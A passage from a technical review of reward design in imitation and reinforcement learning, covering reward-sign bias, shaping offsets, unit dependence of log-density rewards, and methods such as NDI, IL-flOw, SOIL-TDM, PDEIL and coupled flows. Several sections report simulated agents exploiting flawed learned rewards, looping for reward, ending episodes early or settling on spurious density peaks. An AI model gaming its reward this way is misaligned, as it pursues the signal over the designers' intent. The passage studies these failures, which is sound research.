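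Their smallest example has a starting state, a middle state and a goal that ends the episode. The expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. An imitator goes to the middle, back to the start, to the middle again and then to the goal. The step from start to middle makes up half of the moves on each path, so a fully trained discriminator would output 1/2 for it. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's moves and a quarter of the imitator's, so the output for it would be 2/3. The step back earns about zero, because the expert never takes it. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the expert's path earns 1.78 and the detour earns 2.44, so the imitator gains from the step back even though the discriminator correctly classifies it as the imitator's.

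Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, examined how general this is. They assumed a perfect discriminator, with a reward of R for each expert action and 0 for any other. Just before the goal, the agent can take the last expert action and receive R once, or alternate forever between a wrong action and an expert one. The loop gives a higher return whenever the discount factor γ is above about 0.618. With γ = 0.99, its return is nearly 50R.

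Kostrikov and colleagues also tested how much an agent can achieve from the reward's sign alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls over. They replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5, so every step earned 0.69 whatever the robot did. Without any demonstrations, the agent scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than behavioural cloning. A good score on such a task is therefore weak evidence that a learned reward contains any information about the demonstrations.

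The same sign, a reward that is never negative, was harmful on two tasks with a simulated Kuka arm, which had to touch a block quickly or push one block next to another. The agent completely failed to imitate 600 human demonstrations. The fix was to let the discriminator learn a reward for having finished. An extra coordinate marked the end of an episode, and the final step included the discounted sum of this learned reward from then on. With this change, the agent quickly learned from the same demonstrations.

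Jena and colleagues found that the remedy is less reliable when an episode can end in several ways. In one of their grid worlds, opening any of four doors ends the episode, but only the red one counts as success. Agents trained with their version of the method learned suboptimal policies in such worlds, as did agents trained with the reward log D, which encouraged them to end the episode by the quickest route. Jena and colleagues recommend log D − log(1 − D), which can take either sign. If a perfect discriminator gives a reward of R for expert actions and −R for others, the agent doesn't benefit from looping or quitting early. But Kostrikov and colleagues had pointed out that early in training the discriminator easily recognizes the agent, so most of these rewards are negative and the agent learns to quit.

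A designer could not simply transfer the learned reward for finishing to a density model, because every finished episode would contribute the same point and maximum likelihood would push the density there up without limit. A simpler option is to choose the outer offset so that demonstrated states earn about zero, the same as a finished episode. In the example with b = 0, this means m = 1, and the bonuses become 0, −19 and +1.5. The agent then generally gains nothing by finishing sooner or later, although it would still earn more by staying longer in the overrated state.

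*DERAIL* (2020), a collection of small tests for imitation algorithms, includes one that checks whether an algorithm's result depends on the sign of its reward. The agent can alternate between two states or move to a third, which ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version of the test and −1 in the other. If an algorithm does well on one version and badly on the other, the sign of its reward is probably the reason.

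### Adding a constant to every reward

In a task that never ends, adding a constant c to every reward can change how an agent learns, even though it can't change the best policy. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the critic's initial estimates. The constant shifts every true Q-value by c/(1 − γ), or 100c with γ = 0.99, but a new critic still outputs values near zero. If c is positive, these estimates start too low, so an action the agent has tried soon looks better than one it hasn't, and the agent keeps choosing actions it has tried. If c is negative, the estimates start too high, and trying an action lowers its estimate, so the agent moves on to untried ones.

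A log-density bonus adds such a constant by accident. In the example with b = 0 or e⁻¹⁰, an agent that keeps returning to the demonstrated state learns a value of −100 for that state, while its estimates for untried actions are still about 0. The bonus therefore at first drives the agent away from the states it was meant to favor. This effect comes only from the average level of the log-density, regardless of whether the model ranks states correctly.

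Sun and colleagues tested positive and negative constants in three settings, with ten runs each. In the first, agents learned from a fixed set of recorded experience, without exploring. A positive constant improved two standard algorithms, and a negative one made them worse. For simulated walking and running, they gave TD3 three critics, trained on rewards shifted by −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and used a randomly chosen critic for each actor update. This version beat plain TD3 on all five tasks.

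The third setting used *random network distillation*, an exploration method that rewards an agent for reaching states where one network poorly predicts the output of a second, randomly initialized network. This reward starts at about 1 everywhere. Adding it to a standard Q-learning agent made exploration worse. The reward helped after Sun and colleagues subtracted a constant so that it was never positive, and subtracting 1.5 worked better than subtracting 1.

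The five tasks in that third setting were four grid mazes and a car that has to climb a hill. Such tasks normally end when the agent reaches the goal, so a negative constant also rewards it for finishing quickly. Part of the gain may come from this rather than from the critic's starting point. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, object that Sun and colleagues' argument leaves out states that end an episode, where the same constant can change which policy is best.

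### The same example as a potential

With b = 0, the three values used as potentials are Φ = −1, −20 and +0.5. Moving from the demonstrated state to the overrated one earns 0.99 × 0.5 + 1 = 1.495. Moving back earns 0.99 × (−1) − 0.5 = −1.49, or −1.475 after discounting by one step, so the round trip earns 0.02. If the overrated state had a potential of 50, the two moves would earn 50.50 and, after discounting, −50.48. The total would still be 0.02, because the false value cancels whatever its size. Standing still in the demonstrated state for two steps also earns 0.02, so the detour gains nothing.

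An agent that stands still under a potential receives (γ − 1)Φ per step, which is +0.01 in the demonstrated state, −0.005 in the overrated one and +0.2 in the far one. The reward for staying is therefore highest where the density is lowest. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because moving from the demonstrated state to the far one carries a penalty of 18.8, which rewards of 0.2 per step offset only in the very long run. But an agent that starts in the far state receives 0.2 per step without having incurred that penalty. The only sign that staying is a mistake is the much larger reward for leaving, which is 19.01 if the agent can reach the demonstrated state in one move.

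The inner offset reduces this reward to 0.05 with b = e⁻¹⁰ and to zero with b = 1. The outer offset also changes it, because adding m to the potential adds (γ − 1)m to the reward at every step. With b = 0 and m = 20, the reward for standing still is zero in the far state and −0.19 in the demonstrated one. These changes don't matter for an agent that learns perfectly, but the constants can affect how fast a real agent learns.

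Müller and Kudenko worked out which offset helps agents that keep their Q estimates in a table. When all estimates start at Q₀, the first update raises an estimate only if the shaped reward is greater than (1 − γ)Q₀. Good shaping should therefore put moves to a higher potential above this threshold, and put moves to a lower potential and standing still no higher than it. If most steps earn a task reward of r, they recommend shifting every reward by

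c = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

which amounts to an outer offset of m = c/(γ − 1). For the peg task, with r = −1 and estimates that start at zero, this gives c = 1 and m = −100.

They tested the rule on a grid with a goal in the far corner and a potential based on the exact distance to it. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and they tried three starting values for the estimates. For each value, only the offset given by the rule led to the optimal policy within 250,000 steps, even though the potential described the route perfectly whatever the offset.

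When every step earned −1, the recommended offset helped less consistently. The potential has to be zero when an episode ends, so an agent that ends an episode from a state with a potential of around −20 receives about +20, even if time ran out. Some of the five runs got stuck returning to the place where an earlier episode had timed out, while the others found the goal very quickly.

The pattern also appeared with neural networks, in ten runs per setting. On a pole-balancing task with a reward of +1 per step, shaping with c at or below zero helped, and a positive c ruined performance. On the hill-climbing car task, where the reward is −1 per step, c = 1 worked best, and the agent solved the task reliably only with c = 0 or c = 1. The rule gives the right direction in both cases, but it is less exact than in a table because a network's estimates for unvisited states change during training.

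Two of their results cause difficulties for a log-density potential, and the first concerns the scale. In a task that ends at the goal, with a reward of 1 there and 0 elsewhere, the potential must stay between 0 and 1 if the estimates start at zero. If it goes above 1, the potential lost at the end outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. If it goes below 0, ending the episode anywhere looks attractive. In the example with b = e⁻¹⁰, the log-densities after the offset run from −10 to +1, so k would have to be below 1/11, with an outer offset to lift the lowest value to zero. Wu found that a very large k spoiled the final policy in tasks that don't end at the goal. For tasks that do, a bound of this kind is a useful starting point.

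No continuous potential gives the right first signal everywhere. If Φ is positive, an improvement smaller than Φ(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative reward, and if Φ is negative, a decline smaller than |Φ|(1 − γ)/γ earns a positive one. In the far state, where Φ = −20, the agent can move to a state whose potential is up to 0.2 lower and still earn a positive reward. That is a drop of 0.4 in log-density, which a small arm movement could easily cause.

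Müller and Kudenko use an exponential of the potential, with a base of 32 in their experiments, so that the smallest change with a correct signal no longer depends on where the agent is. This suits a potential based on exact distances, but it is a bad idea for a log-density, because the exponential of k log p is p^k, which undoes the logarithm. If the three potentials with b = e⁻¹⁰ are first rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they are 0 for the far state, 0.73 for the demonstrated one and 1 for the overrated one. Raising 32 to these powers gives 1, 12.4 and 32. The overrated state's lead over the demonstrated one was about a third of the demonstrated state's lead over the far one before this step, and is larger than it afterwards.

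### Metres and centimetres

So far the units have been fixed. Suppose the state has ten coordinates, all positions in metres, and someone records them in centimetres instead. By the change-of-variables formula, the density falls by a factor of 100 for each coordinate, so the log-density falls by 10 × log 100, or about 46. The three log-densities become −48, −86 and −45.

With b = 0, every bonus falls by 23, to −24, −43 and −22.5. The differences between states don't change, so this is equivalent to an outer offset of m = −23. If the agent can end the task, it now has a very strong reason to do so.

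With b = e⁻¹⁰ the outcome is worse. All three densities are now far below b, so the bonuses are all −5.00, differing only after the fifteenth decimal place, and the reward keeps practically nothing of what the model learned. To have the same effect in centimetres as in metres, b would have to be 10²⁰ times smaller. Converting from centimetres to metres instead raises log-densities by 46, so the same offset might never take effect, and the robot could receive the huge penalties that b was supposed to prevent.

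With a potential, changing the units also changes the starting value estimates. In the peg task, a state ten steps from the goal has a true value of about −9.6. Shaping with b = 0 starts the estimate for a demonstrated state at −1 when the units are metres, which is optimistic, and at −24 when they are centimetres, which is pessimistic. By Sun and colleagues' argument, the agent using metres would tend to explore and the agent using centimetres would tend to repeat whatever it tried first, even though both learned from the same demonstrations.

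People rarely switch a robot from metres to centimetres halfway through a project, but they often rescale a model's inputs. If each of the ten positions has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, dividing by it to get inputs with a standard deviation of 1 lowers the log-density by 23. Adding or removing coordinates changes it too. A value of b copied from someone else's paper therefore means little without the units and the number of coordinates. It is safer to set log b a fixed distance below the average log-density of held-out demonstrations. In the example, that distance is 8, and it is the same in any units. (The constants in exploration bonuses based on counts do a different job.)

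### Clipping, normalizing and decay

The table applies four changes to the example with b = e⁻¹⁰. The last column gives the overrated state's advantage over the demonstrated one, which must stay below 1 for success in the peg task to remain the better choice.

| Change to the bonus | Demonstrated | Far away | Falsely high | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.00 | −5.00 | +0.50 | 1.50 |
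| Clip at the demonstrated level | −1.00 | −5.00 | −1.00 | 0.00 |
| Subtract the demonstrated average | 0.00 | −4.00 | +1.50 | 1.50 |
| Rescale the range to 0–1 | 0.73 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.27 |
| Lower k to 0.1 | −0.20 | −1.00 | +0.10 | 0.30 |

Of these, only clipping from above removes the advantage, and it does so however high the false density is. Jena and colleagues describe a similar ceiling in adversarial imitation, where practitioners replace 1 − D with a small constant ε when it falls below ε, so −log(1 − D) can't exceed log(1/ε). The constant ε limits the highest rewards, because −log(1 − D) goes to infinity as D approaches 1, whereas b in log(p + b) limits only the lowest. A potential needs both limits, because the policy-invariance theorem requires it to be bounded.

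The height of the clip is a compromise because demonstrated log-densities vary, with a standard deviation of about 2.2 for a bell curve in ten dimensions. A clip at their average gives roughly half of the demonstrated states the same reward, while a clip at their maximum lets an overrated state score several units above the average. Clipping also treats an overrated state as no worse than a demonstrated one. To give it a lower reward, a designer could penalize distance from the average in either direction, as the typicality test does. With a bonus of −k|log p + 2| and no inner offset, the three states would earn 0, −19 and −1.5. Like that test, this bonus would fail to penalize unfamiliar states with an ordinary log-density.

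Subtracting the demonstrated average solves the problem of units, as long as the change of units only multiplies each coordinate by a constant. It also makes the end of an episode roughly neutral. It doesn't correct false density, because it shifts the reward of every state by the same amount. Rescaling to a fixed range seems to help in the table only because it divides k by 5.5. The rescaled reward also depends on the most extreme value the agent has met. If the overrated state had a log-density of 100, the demonstrated state would fall from 0.73 to 0.07, and the difference between demonstrated and far states would almost vanish. The normalizing constants should therefore come from the demonstrations, which the agent can't influence.

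Decaying k to zero removes false and true guidance together. If k falls linearly from 0.5 to zero, the hole becomes better than the overrated state once k is below 1/3, a third of the way through the schedule. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* notes that, for potentials that depend only on the state, the policy-invariance guarantee holds even when the potential changes over time, so lowering k preserves it. Learning may still suffer because the critic's learned values fit the old potential, and Müller and Kudenko warn that these can be too high or too low for the new one.

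With a decaying bonus, the agent may also settle in the overrated state before k reaches 1/3 and never find the hole. A clip prevents this from the start and has little downside, so it makes sense to clip first and use decay to remove any remaining bias. Decay also needs a task reward to take over, which an agent that learns from log-density alone doesn't have.

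## Imitation with log-density as the main reward

In the peg task, the task reward can counteract errors in the density. Several imitation methods train agents mainly on the log-density of the demonstrations, with no task reward to correct them when a state is rated too highly. The theory behind these methods includes a second term that in principle limits the effect of such errors, but it is hard to compute, and most of the methods only approximate it.

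### Log-density plus entropy

Let p_E(s, a) be the distribution of states and actions that the demonstrator meets over whole attempts, and p_π(s, a) the same for an agent with policy π, known as the agent's *occupancy*. Imitation is perfect when the two are equal. One measure of how far apart they are is

KL(p_π ‖ p_E) = E_π[log p_π(s, a) − log p_E(s, a)]

which is zero if they are equal and positive otherwise. Researchers call this the *reverse* KL divergence, because the average runs over the agent's states. The forward divergence averages over the demonstrator's. Changing the sign and splitting the average gives

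−KL(p_π ‖ p_E) = E_π[log p_E(s, a)] + H(p_π)

The first term is the agent's average reward when the reward is log p_E. The second is the entropy of the agent's own occupancy. An agent that maximizes the sum therefore minimizes the reverse KL divergence.

Suppose the demonstrator spends 50% of its time in state A, 30% in B and 20% in C, and the agent can divide its time among them as it likes:

| Agent's time in A, B, C | Average log p | Entropy | Sum |
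|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | −0.69 | 0.00 | −0.69 |
| A third each | −1.17 | 1.10 | −0.07 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | −1.03 | 1.03 | 0.00 |

If log-density is the only reward, the agent does best by staying in A forever, because A is the most likely state. Once the entropy is added, the agent does best by copying the demonstrator exactly.

Suppose the density model is wrong and assigns 40% to a state D that the demonstrator never visited, and 30%, 18% and 12% to A, B and C. The agent stays in D forever without the entropy term, but spends only 40% of its time there with it. The entropy term limits the agent's time in a region the demonstrator never visited to the probability the model assigns to that region, though it doesn't correct the model. This probability is tiny for a narrow peak, such as the high-density box in 30 coordinates.

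### Neural Density Imitation

An agent can sample from its occupancy by acting, but it has no formula for p_π and can't compute the entropy directly. Kim, Jindal and colleagues (2020), in *Imitation with Neural Density Models*, derived a lower bound to maximize instead. They assume a deterministic environment in which different actions always lead to different next states. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the policy, the bound is

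H(p_π) ≥ H(s₀) + (1 + γ) H(π) + γ Σₜ γᵗ I(sₜ₊₁; sₜ)

H(s₀) is the entropy of the start state, which the agent can't change. H(π) is the discounted entropy of the agent's actions. The *mutual information* I measures how much one state reveals about the next.

The derivation splits the occupancy entropy into the entropy of the states and the entropy of the actions given those states. The state distribution is a mixture over all time steps, and the entropy of a mixture is at least the average entropy of its parts, so the bound can treat each time step separately. The state entropy at each step is the mutual information with the previous state plus the entropy that remains once the previous state is known. Under the assumption about the environment, this remaining entropy comes only from the choice of action.

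Treating the time steps separately can put the bound far below the true entropy. Ignoring discounting, a robot that always walks the same path through 1,000 different states has an occupancy entropy of log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. But it is in the same state at a given time step on every run, so the bound is zero, the same as for a robot that never moves. The exact entropy term would discourage an agent from staying at a false peak, but this bound may not. Kim, Jindal and colleagues note that the gap shrinks as the distribution of states stabilizes over time.

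Their method, Neural Density Imitation (NDI), has two phases. It first fits a density model q to the demonstrations, and then trains an agent on the reward

log q(s, a) − λ_π log π(a|s) + λ_f r_f

The middle term rewards varied actions. The last term replaces the mutual information with a fixed formula that favours consecutive states being closer together than states drawn at random from past attempts. The learning algorithm is Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a relative of TD3 that has the action entropy built in. SAC tunes λ_π automatically, while λ_f is only 0.005, so in practice the reward is mostly log-density plus action entropy.

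They tried two density models. The first, MADE, is an autoregressive network like the layers of Wu's flow, but with a mixture of bell curves for each coordinate. The second is an *energy-based model*, whose network outputs a log-density up to an unknown constant. They trained it by matching the slope of the log-density at the demonstrations, which avoids computing the constant. A constant in the reward affects the best policy if a robot can end an episode by falling over, as the Hopper example showed, so their argument that it has no effect doesn't hold for such tasks.

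### Spurious peaks on Ant

The tests used five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agents trained without access to the true reward, which mostly measures forward speed. The scores below are averages over five seeds with one demonstration each. GAIL is a standard adversarial imitation method.

| Method | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 1,432 | 2,674 | 1,691 | 1,425 | 353 |
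| GAIL | 3,261 | 3,017 | 3,957 | 2,299 | 204 |
| NDI with MADE | 3,288 | 4,119 | 4,518 | 555 | 6,088 |
| NDI with energy-based model | 3,458 | 4,511 | 5,061 | 4,293 | 5,305 |
| Demonstrator | 3,567 | 4,142 | 5,006 | 4,362 | 5,417 |

A log-density reward can evidently work very well from a single demonstration, even on Humanoid, where states and actions together have 393 coordinates. The exception is MADE on Ant, a four-legged robot with 119 coordinates. Kim, Jindal and colleagues report that the agent converged to "spurious modes" of the density, which are peaks that don't belong to the demonstrated behaviour. Even with 25 demonstrations, MADE scored only 1,023, while behavioural cloning scored 3,596. The number of coordinates can't be the only cause, since MADE succeeded on Humanoid, which has more.

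This is much more direct evidence of an agent exploiting a density model than anything in Wu's experiments. But it is a brief remark, and it doesn't compare the log-densities at the false peaks with those at the demonstrations. A peak can trap an agent without being higher than the demonstrations if every small step away from it lowers the reward. The researchers also kept the agent with the highest learned reward from each run, and that agent was bad every time. Either the model gave bad behaviour too high a reward, or the run never produced a good agent.

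The two density models used networks of the same size, with a normalization that limits how steeply each layer's output can change. The energy-based model's network outputs the log-density itself, so this limit rules out very sharp peaks. MADE's network outputs the centres and widths of bell curves, and a narrow bell curve gives a steep log-density however smooth the network is. This may be why only MADE failed on Ant, but nobody has tested it.

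### Density and speed

They also examined the energy-based model away from the demonstrations. They drew states and actions uniformly between the lowest and highest demonstrated values of each coordinate, summed the density over the sampled actions to get a density for each state, and plotted its logarithm against forward velocity. On four of the five tasks, faster states tended to have a higher log-density, as expected if the demonstrator ran fast. On the fifth, Humanoid, this correlation appeared only among demonstrated states.

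The check is useful because it covers unfamiliar inputs, but like Wu's noise plot, it can miss a few false peaks. Most uniformly drawn states also combine joint angles and speeds that a robot could hardly reach together. Humanoid failed the check, yet its agent still matched the demonstrator, so a poor result doesn't rule out successful imitation. A plot of MADE's density for the states the Ant agents ended up in would have been more informative.

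Varying λ_f had the effect expected from the three-state example. On HalfCheetah, lowering it from 0.005 to 0.0001 raised the score from 4,511 to 5,697, well above the demonstrator's 4,142. The distance between the agent's actions and the demonstrator's also rose, from 0.17 to 0.32 on a scale where a random policy is at 1. Kim, Jindal and colleagues explain this as the agent concentrating on the peak of the demonstrator's distribution. Running faster than the demonstrator is better for the task but worse as imitation, and concentrating on the peak raised the score only because this peak lay at a high speed. At λ_f = 0.1 the entropy bonus dominated the reward, and every robot did badly.

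### Letting the agent choose the noise

Chang, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2022), in *IL-flOw*, imitate from recordings that contain states but no actions. Their reward is the log-density of a transition,

r = log p_E(s′|s)

where s′ is the next state. It measures whether the demonstrator would have moved from s to s′, and leaves out whether the demonstrator would have been in s at all. For a state far from the demonstrations, this conditional density is pure extrapolation. A fallen robot that lies still has a very predictable next state, and a flow that has learned that states change little from one step to the next might rate its transitions highly.

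The objective again includes an entropy term, here for the agent's sequence of states. If each pair of states determines the action between them, the entropy of the next state is

H(s′|s) = H(π(·|s)) + E[log |ds′/da|]

and the last term measures how strongly the action affects the next state. Chang and colleagues drop it, on the grounds that it is constant if the dynamics are roughly linear. Strictly, the formula needs as many action coordinates as state coordinates, and Hopper has 3 and 11. What remains is the entropy of the actions, as in NDI. An agent can earn that by shaking its motors at random in a pose where this changes little.

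They write that with few demonstrations, one has little control over the log-density of behaviour unlike the demonstrator's, and that the reward for such behaviour may be noisy and biased. They therefore train the flow with noise. For each demonstrated transition, they draw a noise level h between 0 and 4.5, add random noise of that size to both states, and give the flow h as an input. The flow learns a family of densities, from a sharp one at h = 0 to one that is mostly noise at h = 4.5.

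The agent uses an extra action to choose the noise level h at every step. For example, suppose the demonstrated next states follow a one-dimensional bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the agent misses their centre by 1. The log-density is −48.6 without noise, but only −1.4 if the agent chooses h ≈ 1. For misses larger than the original spread, the best available log-density is −log(distance) − 1.42, which decreases slowly with distance but never becomes flat. Close to the centre, the agent does better with h = 0, which gives a log-density of about 1.4, compared with −0.9 for h = 1. The agent should therefore lower the noise by itself as it improves.

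The weakness is that the agent can always select the level that rates it highest. If the flow has a false peak at h = 0, the smoother densities don't remove it, because the agent can simply choose h = 0 there. Noise gives a lost agent some guidance, and training on noisy transitions teaches the flow about the surroundings of the demonstrations. It can't vouch for states further away. (Energy-based rewards also combine several noise levels, in a different way.)

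### Results with 10, 20 and 40 demonstrations

Chang and colleagues tested their method on three MuJoCo tasks, with three seeds and a million training steps. For each setting, the table compares their method's average score with that of the best of four competing methods that also learn from states alone.

| Task (demonstrator's score) | Method | 10 demonstrations | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
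| Hopper (3,420) | IL-flOw | 3,307 | 3,140 | 3,313 |
| | Best competitor | 3,187 | 3,116 | 3,162 |
| Walker (4,370) | IL-flOw | 4,066 | 4,254 | 4,203 |
| | Best competitor | 1,859 | 2,063 | 1,828 |
| HalfCheetah (11,340) | IL-flOw | 8,043 | 11,552 | 11,711 |
| | Best competitor | 8,123 | 8,432 | 8,198 |

IL-flOw reports that its method beats every competitor on all three tasks, which is almost right. With 10 demonstrations on HalfCheetah, the method finished slightly behind two competitors and reached only 71% of the demonstrator's score. Its lead on Hopper is small, given that only three seeds were run. Its Walker results are impressive for every number of demonstrations tested.

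They also compared log-density with true reward for held-out demonstrations, the demonstrator with random disturbances added to its actions, and completely random actions. Log-density rose with true reward, and random behaviour scored very low. This comparison covers states that an agent visits early in training, so it is a better check than uniform sampling. But none of the policies compared were trained to seek high density. The agents' final scores are stronger evidence, because an agent stuck on a false peak would be unlikely to run as well as the demonstrator. The scores don't show that the noise was responsible, since there was no run without it.

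### The demonstrator's log-density on its own

Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, supply the missing comparison. Their method, SOIL-TDM, also uses a flow for p_E(s′|s), but it doesn't assume that the rest of the entropy is constant. By Bayes' rule, the agent's own transition density is

p_π(s′|s) = p(s′|s, a) · π(a|s) / π′(a|s, s′)

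where p(s′|s, a) describes how the environment responds to an action, and π′(a|s, s′) is the probability of the action given the states before and after it. Two more flows learn these from the agent's experience. The reward becomes

r = log p_E(s′|s) − log p(s′|s, a) + log π′(a|s, s′)

and SAC adds −log π(a|s) through its entropy term. The sum is log p_E(s′|s) − log p_π(s′|s), the logarithm of a ratio. For the robot lying still, the first term may be high, but the next state is also easy to predict from the state and the action, so the second term takes much of the gain away.

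In an ablation (an experiment that removes part of a method), they kept only log p_E(s′|s). On simulated robots in PyBullet, another physics simulator, this scored much lower than the full method. It reached the demonstrator's level only with many demonstrations, and the largest number tested was 10. That fits IL-flOw's results, which start at 10 demonstrations, although the simulators differ. The ablation shows that the demonstrator's log-density alone is an unreliable reward when data are scarce, but it doesn't show whether the agents ended up at false peaks.

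Another of their measurements points to the opposite error. They computed the average log-density of 20 unseen demonstrations, which a good model should rate highly:

| Noise during training | Hopper, 1 demonstration | Hopper, 10 | Walker, 1 | Walker, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −171.3 | −70.9 | −∞ | −180.1 |
| Constant | −31.6 | 40.8 | 42.1 | 58.1 |
| Decreasing | 14.4 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 67.4 |

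Without noise, the flow overfit its few demonstrations so badly that it assigned almost no density to other demonstrations by the same expert. An agent that imitated the expert perfectly would therefore get a very low reward. Any region with mediocre density could then draw the agent away from the expert's behavior, even if the flow didn't overestimate the density there. Noise mostly fixes this, and it also improved the agents trained on the demonstrator's log-density alone. Boborzi and colleagues prefer noise that decreases during training, although constant noise gave better values for Hopper with 10 demonstrations.

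Two settings in their experiments affect how much harm a false density can do. They clip each logarithm to between −15 and one billion, and the upper limit is too high to limit falsely high densities. They use very low discount factors, 0.7 on two tasks and 0.9 on the others. With γ = 0.7, a reward ten steps away counts for less than 3% of its value, so the agent has little reason to travel to a distant peak.

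The method's estimate of the KL divergence can also fall below zero during training, though a true divergence can't be negative. Boborzi and colleagues attribute this to errors in the learned quantities, which typically have values of 50 to 100 and are summed over about 500 steps. They still found the estimate good enough for choosing the best agent without the true reward. When agents were chosen this way, SOIL-TDM matched or beat its competitors in all but three of the settings tested.

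### A small number in the denominator

If the reward contains the agent's own density as a denominator, no separate entropy term is needed. But the denominator is also an estimate. Liu, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Probability Density Estimation Based Imitation Learning*, use a ratio without a logarithm:

r(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / p_π(s)

With exact densities, the agent's state density cancels when one averages over its states, and the objective becomes how often the agent picks the demonstrator's action in the demonstrator's states. They prove that a deterministic demonstrator's policy is then optimal. (If the demonstrator varied its actions, the agent would do best to always pick the likeliest one.)

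With estimated densities, they found what they call a *misleading reward*. When the agent reaches a state for the first time, the estimate of p_π(s) is close to zero, because no earlier state was nearby. Dividing by it gives an enormous reward for what may be a completely wrong state. Their method, PDEIL, therefore mixes the demonstrator's density into the denominator:

r(s, a) = p_E(s, a) / [α p_E(s) + (1 − α) p_π(s)]

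With α = 0.5, the part of the reward that depends only on the state can't exceed 2. If p_E(s) is 1 and p_π(s) falls from 0.1 to 0.05, the original ratio doubles from 10 to 20, while the mixed ratio rises from 1.82 to 1.90.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two small tasks, balancing a pole and swinging up a pendulum, with simple bell curves as density models for the states. On the pendulum, the agent did badly with α = 0 and well with α = 0.5. They take this as a sign that the misleading reward occurred, which is plausible, though they inferred it from the scores. The mixture protects only against a denominator that is too small. If p_E(s) is falsely high in a state that the agent has barely visited, the state's part of the reward is close to its maximum of 2.

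### Independent and coupled flows

Freund, Sarafian and Kraus (2023), in *A Coupled Flow Approach to Imitation Learning*, start from the logarithm of the full ratio, log p_E(s, a) − log p_π(s, a). They report that it fails to take the obvious approach of training one flow on the demonstration and another on the agent's experience, then subtracting their log-densities. This is partly because each flow is evaluated on data the other was trained on, where its values mean little.

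Their remedy trains the two flows together. It uses the Donsker–Varadhan formula, which expresses the reverse KL divergence as the highest value of

E_π[x(s, a)] − log E_E[exp x(s, a)]

over all functions x. The best x is log p_π − log p_E plus a constant. They define x as the difference between the log-densities of two flows and adjust both to maximize this expression. Training raises x on the agent's data and lowers it on the demonstrator's, so both flows get feedback on both kinds of data. The reward is −x, after a squashing function has limited it to between −6 and 6.

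The variants were tested on the same five MuJoCo robots with a single demonstration and five seeds each. A score of 1 equals the demonstrator's performance. Where there are two scores, the second comes from training the flows on data with added noise.

| Reward | Average score |
|---|---|
| Coupled flows | 1.012 |
| Coupled flows without squashing | 0.091 |
| Ordinary network in place of the flows | 0.196 / 0.190 |
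| Independent flows | 0.158 / 0.127 |
| Demonstrator's log-density alone | 0.051 / 0.001 |

The last row seems to contradict NDI, which reached the demonstrator's level from one demonstration with nearly the same reward. Freund and colleagues describe their version as akin to NDI without the r_f term, and couldn't run the original because no code was available. They used a single-layer flow with default settings on unnormalized inputs, while NDI used a different density model, a limit on the steepness of each layer and an automatically tuned entropy weight. Episodes that end early can't explain the whole gap, since HalfCheetah episodes don't end early and the log-density alone scored about zero there too. The safest conclusion is that this reward is very sensitive to the density model and its settings. Freund and colleagues also call NDI's entropy bound superfluous because weakening it didn't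 hurt the scores, but weakening it did make the agents resemble the demonstrator less.

Before any reinforcement learning, they checked a reward by training a behavioural-cloning agent and saving copies of it during training. They then trained the reward model on these copies as if they were successive stages of a learning agent, and plotted the learned reward against the true one. On HalfCheetah, the coupled flows' learned reward rose with the true reward and dropped only beyond the demonstrator's level. The independent flows' learned reward showed no upward trend, so it should give an agent no incentive to improve. Yet the independent flows did best on HalfCheetah, scoring 0.64 there and 0.14 or less on the other tasks.

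Conversely, a reward can pass this check by ranking a fixed set of behaviours correctly and still fail once an agent starts to optimize it. Replacing the flows with an ordinary network produced a good curve on HalfCheetah, but an agent that learned from this reward scored zero.

### When a ratio cancels errors

Write each estimated log-density as the true one plus an error, e_E for the demonstrator's model and e_π for the agent's. The estimated log-ratio is then

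log p_E − log p_π + (e_E − e_π)

Only the difference between the errors matters, so effects that inflate both densities equally cancel. As with the image models, changes of units or coordinates cancel exactly, and a general tendency to assign higher density to simple or predictable inputs should largely cancel if both models have the same design and similar training.

Errors that come from the training data don't cancel. When the agent has spent a long time in a state that the demonstrator never visited, the agent's model has plenty of training data there and is fairly accurate, but the demonstrator's model has to extrapolate, so e_E remains in full. In a state new to both, the data constrain neither error, and the two need not be equal. The image experiments showed the same limit, where taking the ratio to a second model fixed the results on one pair of datasets and ruined them on another.

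Independent models do have one safeguard: the log-ratio in a state falls as the agent spends more time there. Suppose the agent spends 90% of its time in the unvisited state D, under the model that gives D 40%. The log-ratio in D is then log(0.4/0.9), or −0.81. If the agent divides the rest of its time in the model's proportions, the log-ratio in A, B and C is +1.79, which draws the agent back to them. It settles at 40% in D, as it does with the entropy term. This works only if the agent's model stays accurate as its behaviour changes, and even then the agent spends 40% of its time in the wrong state.

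Coupled training can remove this remaining error. When the agent visits D, its data there raise x, and no demonstration in D lowers it again, so the reward for D keeps falling until the squashing function limits it. Neither a fixed model nor a separately trained pair can use the agent's visits as evidence against the false density. However, coupled training can correct the error only after the agent has visited D. It also requires retraining both flows every 1,000 steps, so the agent learns from a changing reward, which NDI and IL-flOw were designed to avoid.

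## Video prediction models as reward functions

The imitation methods described so far need recordings of the expert's joint angles and speeds, but often only a video exists. A density model trained on video can still provide a reward, but its inputs are images, the type of data for which falsely high density is best documented. The model also has to account for time, so the reward depends on how each frame follows from the ones before it.

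*Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023) introduced VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards). In VIPER, the agent's reward is the log-likelihood of each new frame under a model trained on expert videos.

### From frames to codes

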